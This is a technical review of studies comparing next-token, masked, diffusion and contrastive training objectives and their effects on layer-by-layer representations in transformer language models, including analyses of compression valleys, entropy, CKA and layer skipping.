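In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer transformer on three objectives. One version predicted the next token, another restored hidden tokens, and the third was the encoder of a translation model, which passes its output to a separate decoder that writes the translation. All three started from the same random weights and learned from the same English sentences, 5.8 million of them in the main experiment. The patterns the paper reports also held with other amounts of data, with French instead of German as the target language, and with other starting weights.

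Besides the prediction target, the models differed in context and training length. The next-token model could use only earlier tokens, while the other two used the whole sentence. The masked model trained for a million steps, while the others trained only until they stopped improving.

Voita and colleagues wanted to know how much a token's vector reveals, at each layer, about the token that entered the network at that position. They collected the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between the token $W$ and the cluster $C$:

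$$I(W;C) = \sum_{w,c} P(w,c)\,\ln\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

The mutual information between cluster and token is zero if knowing the cluster doesn't help predict the token. With 1,000 distinct tokens, its maximum is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which it reaches only if all the tokens are equally common and each cluster contains only one of them.

Information about the input token fell from layer to layer in the next-token model, and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. A position can regain this information because attention brings in clues from the rest of the sentence.

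For a masked model, an intact token is both the input and the correct prediction, so Voita and colleagues also measured positions where a random token had replaced the original. At those positions, information about the replacement fell with depth while information about the original rose. In the next-token model, information about the input token likewise fell with depth while information about the token to be predicted rose.

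Skean and colleagues propose that autoregressive models discard detail at mid-depth and then expand what the prediction needs. In these matched models, that sequence was more distinct with masked training than with autoregressive training. Voita and colleagues describe the masked model as first encoding the context and then reconstructing the token.

Voita and colleagues also checked whether each vector and its nearest neighbours at the same layer shared a grammatical label, which describes how a word combines with the words around it. In the masked model, neighbours shared this label less often in the higher layers. In the next-token model, information about the grammar of the preceding words built up, then faded as information about the following words formed. Late layers therefore lost grammatical information under both objectives, which fits the explanation that middle layers have better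 features because late layers specialise in the training task. The translation encoder, whose decoder makes the predictions, showed only the encoding stage.

These measurements do not show whether any of the models had a compression valley. If the vectors all lie on one line through the origin, with a separate stretch for each token, matrix-based entropy is zero but mutual information can be as high as 6.9 nats. If the vectors instead point in random directions unrelated to the token, entropy is high and mutual information is zero. Voita and colleagues also pooled tokens from many sentences, whereas the valley is measured over the tokens of one text.

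The paper showed that the choice of objective changes the layers far more than the random starting weights do. It used a form of canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well a linear transformation maps one set of vectors onto another. By this measure, the masked and translation models resembled each other more than either resembled the next-token model. The paper offers two possible explanations, which the experiment cannot separate: both models have access to the whole sentence, and both represent mainly the current token instead of the next one.

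### Matched encoders and decoders

Later groups repeated the comparison at much larger scale. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. All used the architecture of EuroBERT, the multilingual encoder whose feed-forward activations collapse at mid-depth, and trained on the same English web text in the same order. The main models trained on 100 billion tokens. Only the next-token models used a causal attention mask, and the masked models were trained with 20% to 50% of the tokens hidden.

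Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then finetuned every model on 12 datasets, with attention in both directions throughout. Masked training worked better for classifying texts and answering questions. For labelling individual tokens, such as picking out names, next-token training worked as well or better. Models trained on next-token prediction also learned faster, and scored higher on text classification and question answering for about the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps.

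These scores are for whole finetuned models, so they cannot show which layer had the best features. Finetuning can also make the last layer the best, as it did in the experiment by Odonnat and colleagues.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced Ettin, a set of encoders and decoders trained in matched pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoders score higher at every size on two of the measures the paper reports, and the decoders score higher on a third. These measures score whole models rather than individual layers.

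In the third comparison, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one 12-layer model of each type on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, with the same width, optimiser, batch size and number of steps. The diffusion model has attention in both directions, an extra module that receives the current masking level, and 31.6% more parameters, although Vicentino describes the way of generating text as the only variable. Vicentino used one random seed and measured training loss and the variety of the generated stories, but ran no downstream tests or layer-by-layer analysis.

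The autoregressive model reached its lowest validation loss at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. This difference complicates a layer-by-layer comparison because Pythia's compression valley deepens during training. If two models learn at different speeds, measuring both after the same number of steps may compare an early stage of one with a late stage of the other.

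| Study | Held fixed | Changed along with the target | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Data, architecture, starting weights | Attention mask, share of positions in the loss, training length | Information about tokens at every layer |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | Data and their order, architecture, number of steps | Attention mask, share of positions in the loss | Scores after finetuning |
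| *Seq vs Seq* | Matched pairs of encoders and decoders | Attention mask, share of positions in the loss | Scores of whole models |
| Vicentino | Data, layers, width, optimiser, number of steps | Attention mask, share of positions in the loss, parameter count, extra input | Loss and variety of generated text |

In all four studies, the attention mask changed along with the objective. The mask and the objective are hard to separate, because a model that could attend to later tokens would learn to copy the next token instead of predicting it. The share of positions that count toward the loss is easier to isolate. A researcher could train two decoders that are identical except that the first has a next-token loss at every position and the second at a random 40% of positions. If mid-depth compression depended on having a loss at every position, the second decoder should show less of it.

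Researchers could answer a more basic question, whether masked models have a valley too, by computing prompt entropy at each layer of the models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained. This would require no further training, since the group released all its checkpoints. The models don't have the many other differences that separate BERT from Pythia, and their EuroBERT-style blocks use pre-norm, so massive activations could persist in the residual stream under either objective. If only the next-token models had a valley, the cause would have to be the objective or the changes that come with it.

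The same collection includes models trained first with next-token prediction and then with masking. For the same total number of steps, models that spent the first quarter on next-token prediction scored better after finetuning than models trained only with masking. If next-token training causes mid-depth compression, testing these models would also show whether later masked training removes it.

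### Diffusion training from scratch and after autoregressive training

The masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream provide a rougher comparison at a larger scale. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaDA as trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, and Dream as adapted from an autoregressive model with training on 580 billion tokens. That autoregressive model was Qwen2.5, so Goel and colleagues compared all three. Dream should resemble LLaDA if the current objective determines how the layers work, and Qwen2.5 if the effects of the first objective persist.

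Goel and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at consecutive layers. A value near one means the layer barely changed the vector's direction. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and was lowest in the last eight layers. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and its similarity dipped between layers 2 and 6. Dream's similarity stayed close to Qwen2.5's at all depths.

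They then removed layers to test whether those with high similarity were really redundant. They skipped the layers that turned the vectors least, never two in a row, and tested the models on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The table gives the share of the original score that each model kept, averaged over the four:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base |
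|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

Goel and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-Instruct with the base version of Dream and conclude that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of missing layers. But Qwen2.5-Instruct was also trained to follow instructions, and Dream's Instruct version is no more tolerant than Qwen's. The difference may therefore come from instruction training rather than the diffusion objective.

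Calling the early layers of LLaDA redundant also needs some care, because they may each do little and still do a lot together. When Goel and colleagues allowed adjacent layers to be skipped together, skipping eight layers reduced the share of its mathematics score that LLaDA kept from 94% to 40%. A similarity of 0.95 between a layer's input and output corresponds to a turn of 18 degrees, and after 12 such turns, each in a new direction, the similarity to the starting vector is only 0.54.

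#### Why similarity between layers is not entropy

The plateau in LLaDA does not show whether the model has a compression valley. Cosine similarity between layers compares one token's vectors at different depths, while entropy depends on all the token vectors of a text within one layer. If a layer rotated every vector in a text by 90 degrees in the same way, each token's similarity to its previous vector could fall to zero, but the dot products between tokens, and therefore the entropy, would stay the same.

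The reverse case, where cosine similarity stays high but entropy falls, matters more for decoders. If a layer makes the first of 100 token vectors a hundred times longer without changing any vector's direction, the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is exactly one for every token. The layer then looks redundant, yet entropy can fall from 4.6 to 0.10 nats. Goel and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it ignores length, and they acknowledge that it does not capture the information in a representation.

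In the same paper, Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens within each layer, which comes closer to measuring entropy. In LLaDA, the similarity was above 0.9 in roughly the first half of the network and lower after that. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the vectors changed considerably from one token to the next at every depth.

How low an entropy this implies depends on how similar the more distant tokens are. For 100 vectors of equal length, the entropy would be about 0.8 nats if every pair had a similarity of 0.9, and about 3 nats if the similarity were 0.9 for neighbours, 0.81 for tokens two apart and so on. Both are well below the maximum of 4.6 nats. Leaving aside differences in length, the ordinary tokens in LLaDA's early layers may therefore be more alike than those in Qwen2.5. One would expect the opposite if autoregressive training were the main reason tokens become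 alike.

Part of this similarity could come from how diffusion models generate text. The positions LLaDA has not yet filled in all contain the same mask token, so their vectors start out alike. Dream also fills in masked positions, but its vectors were less similar. Measuring entropy on texts with no masked positions would remove this effect.

#### How much the first objective persists

Dream resembles Qwen2.5 and could have kept a compression valley from it, so finding one in Dream would not show that diffusion training produces valleys. Testing the autoregressive explanation on diffusion models requires LLaDA or another model trained from scratch.

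The resemblance also suggests that the profile across layers can persist without continued next-token prediction. If it couldn't, 580 billion tokens of diffusion training should have changed it more. The first objective may lead the network to one workable division of labour among its layers, which later training puts little pressure on the network to change.

However, Dream shares Qwen2.5's architecture as well as its starting weights, so the similar profile might come from the architecture. LLaDA differs from Qwen2.5 in its number of layers and training data as well as its objective. Goel and colleagues note that they could find no other diffusion model of comparable size trained from scratch. Training a model with Qwen2.5's architecture from random weights on a diffusion objective would separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the architecture.

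The effects of the original objective also persist in the Ettin models, which offer a more controlled comparison. After training pairs of encoders and decoders, *Seq vs Seq* continued training each decoder on a masked objective and each encoder on next-token prediction. At 400 million parameters, the original encoder leads on two of the three measures. On one of these, it scored 91.3 and the original decoder 88.2, and converting the decoder lowered its score slightly to 87.6. On the other, conversion worked much better, raising the decoder's score from 39.9 to 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the original encoder. On the third measure, the original decoder led with 53.1 to the encoder's 48.2, and converting the encoder raised its score only to 49.1.

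The conversions were short, with decoders training on 50 billion tokens of the masked objective after up to 1.7 trillion tokens of the original one. A longer conversion might close more of the gap. Like the other Ettin scores, these scores measure whole models and do not show which layers account for the persistent differences.

### Turning Llama 3 into a text encoder

LLM2Vec first removes Llama 3's causal mask and trains the model to predict hidden tokens, reading each prediction from the position before the hidden token, as in next-token prediction. The unsupervised version then uses contrastive training, with each matching pair made by processing the same text twice with different random parts of the network switched off. The supervised version learns from labelled pairs of related texts.

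Prompt entropy rose in the unsupervised version and fell in the supervised one, so moving away from next-token prediction does not determine whether entropy rises or falls. Skean and colleagues also found that both versions were less sensitive to typing errors, so this kind of robustness can improve in either case.

Contrastive training compares whole texts, so a model can reduce the loss by moving the representations of all the tokens in a text towards one direction specific to that text, which lowers prompt entropy. This could explain why the supervised version has lower entropy, but the unsupervised version also had a contrastive stage, so the strength or data of that stage must matter too.

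A change in the length of the first token's vector could explain either result more simply. In the 100-token example, halving the long vector's length from 100 to 50 raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.34 nats, even if the other 99 vectors don't change. Skean and colleagues did not report vector lengths for the LLM2Vec models, so the rise could come from a modest change to a single token.

Entropy can also change without a new objective, so a change after further training is not in itself evidence about the objective. Another of their comparisons was between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra training on mathematics and worked solutions. Both are autoregressive models with a causal mask, but Qwen2.5-Math had higher prompt entropy, with less variation between examples. Skean and colleagues suggest that it keeps more of the context for multi-step reasoning.

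### A next-token phase in encoder training

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, made the opposite change and temporarily trained masked encoders on next-token prediction. They started from ModernBERT, a recent encoder, and its French counterpart, and adapted both to medical text. In the main French experiment, they trained a 22-layer model on 10 billion tokens with a causal mask and next-token prediction, then on 1 billion tokens with bidirectional attention and masked training. They also trained a comparison model on the same text, using masked training throughout.

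The next-token phase raised the average score on eight French medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6 after finetuning. The gain was smaller in a larger French model (1.2 points) and in English (0.3 to 0.8 points). To find out which layers the gain depended on, Touchent and de la Clergerie froze a block of layers during part of the training:

| Training of the French model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked training throughout | 58.9 |
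| Next-token phase, no layers frozen | 61.6 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen during the next-token phase | 59.3 |
| Layers 8–14 frozen during the next-token phase | 61.2 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen during the return to masked training | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers removed most of the benefit, but freezing the middle layers removed almost none. When masked training resumed, the low layers also kept what they had learned. Touchent and de la Clergerie did not freeze layers 15–21, so the benefit may depend on the late layers too.

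They also compared the two finished models layer by layer with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They averaged the token vectors of each text, put the averages from one model into a matrix $X$ and those from the other into $Y$, subtracted the column means, and computed

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}, \qquad K = XX^\top,\; L = YY^\top$$

CKA is one when the two models arrange the texts in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. To allow for chance, Touchent and de la Clergerie divided the difference ($1-\mathrm{CKA}$) between the next-token and masked models by the difference between two masked models with different random seeds. This ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0–7 and close to one in the middle and late layers.

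The middle layers changed a great deal under either objective, so a ratio near one does not mean that the next-token phase left them unchanged. They also differed a lot between two masked models, and this much variation could hide an effect of the objective. The freezing results are stronger evidence because they test what the layers contribute to the final score.

Copying trained layers from one model into the other gave a less clear result. On a test of sorting clinical cases, a linear probe on the frozen model scored 32.8 after masked training alone and 39.9 with the next-token phase. Copying the second model's low layers into the first lowered the score by 0.9 points, while copying its middle layers raised it by 2.5, about a third of the gap. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute this to a mismatch, since each group of layers had adapted to the others during training. The low layers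 have to change during the next-token phase, but the benefit depends on how the rest of the network adapts to them.

The freezing tests are at most limited evidence against the idea that next-token training works mainly by building a bottleneck in the middle layers. They measured finetuned scores on medical tasks rather than the mid-layer advantage, and a short phase of next-token training in an already trained encoder may have different effects from next-token training from scratch.

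The tests also don't rule out next-token training as a cause of the valley. The long token vector in decoders forms in an early block, so a change in the low layers could produce compression at mid-depth. CKA would probably not detect such a change, because averaging over tokens and subtracting the mean removes a vector that is the same in every text. Measuring prompt entropy before, during and after the next-token phase would test whether such a vector forms under the causal mask and whether it survives the return to masked training.

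Touchent and de la Clergerie think the benefit comes from the denser feedback of next-token prediction, and a reverse experiment gives this some support. They trained Gemma 3 270M, a small Google decoder, on the masked objective without a causal mask, then returned it to next-token prediction. The masked phase left a difference of 26% by the same CKA measure, compared with 67% for a French encoder of similar size.

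Next-token prediction may therefore erase the effects of masked training more easily than masked training erases those of next-token prediction, which would also fit Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5. However, the two models in this comparison differ in architecture, language and earlier training, and even two masked versions of the smaller French encoder with different seeds differed by about 50%.

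### Embedding models built from decoders

Contrastive tuning changes what a decoder's last layer is trained to do. An embedding model turns each input into a vector for search and comparison, and that vector usually comes from the last layer. If a decoder's last layer does badly because it specialises in next-token prediction, training it to produce good vectors should make it the best layer.

Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B layer by layer on finding the right document page for a query, across 24 collections. The model started as a decoder that answers questions about images and text, and was then trained contrastively on the vector of its final token.

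The score adds two parts. One compares the final-token vectors of the query and the page. The other matches each remaining token of the query with its most similar token in the page and averages these similarities. Zhang, Kam and colleagues first took both parts from the same layer, and then kept the final-token vector at the last layer while varying only the layer that supplied the other tokens:

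| Layer (of 28) | Both parts from this layer | Final-token vector always from layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.6 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 62.3 | 79.8 |
| 12 | 64.8 | 79.7 |
| 16 | 60.7 | 79.7 |
| 20 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| 24 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| 28 | 80.1 | 80.1 |

When all the features came from a single layer, the last layer was clearly the best. Scores also dipped at layer 16, a little past half depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found a similar dip for text embeddings. A model can therefore have its best features in the last layer and still have weak ones in the middle.

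The right-hand column is almost flat, with layer 20 marginally ahead of the last. Contrastive training acted directly only on the final token's vector, so there was less reason to expect the other tokens' vectors to be best in the last layer. But the final-token part of the score is the same in every row, which leaves little room for the other part to change the total. In jina-embeddings-v4, which has its own trained method for matching individual tokens, the last layer's tokens did best by more than 2.5 points on a smaller set of collections. This is consistent with the explanation that features are best where the training loss acts on them directly.

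The same paper compares the tuned model with Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the decoder it started from. Using only the token-matching part at the last layer, contrastive training raised the share of searches that ranked the right image first from 15.6% to 61.2%. On document pages, it raised the score from 7.9 to 68.7.

Zhang, Kam and colleagues report no layer-by-layer scores for the original decoder, so their result does not show that the training moved the best layer to the end. The test also compares raw vectors, so some of the improvement may come from removing a component that all tokens shared, which a linear probe could have ignored even before the training. Running the same test and a linear probe on every layer of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct would settle both points.

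Contrastive tuning does not always make the last layer the best one. In the 2024 study by Skean and colleagues, an earlier layer of LLM2Vec beat the last layer on every MTEB task. Their result may differ from that of Zhang, Kam and colleagues because the latter tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding on retrieval, the kind of task it was built for, while most of the MTEB tasks Skean and colleagues used are of other kinds.

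Joint-embedding training can also be applied to language models. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes LLM-JEPA, which trains Llama 3 and Gemma 2 so that the representations of a text description and its matching code can predict each other. The survey reports better results than ordinary finetuning on tasks that include school mathematics and database queries. Training the same base model each way on the same pairs, then comparing the layers, would test whether a joint-embedding objective strengthens the last layer when the architecture and earlier autoregressive training are held fixed.
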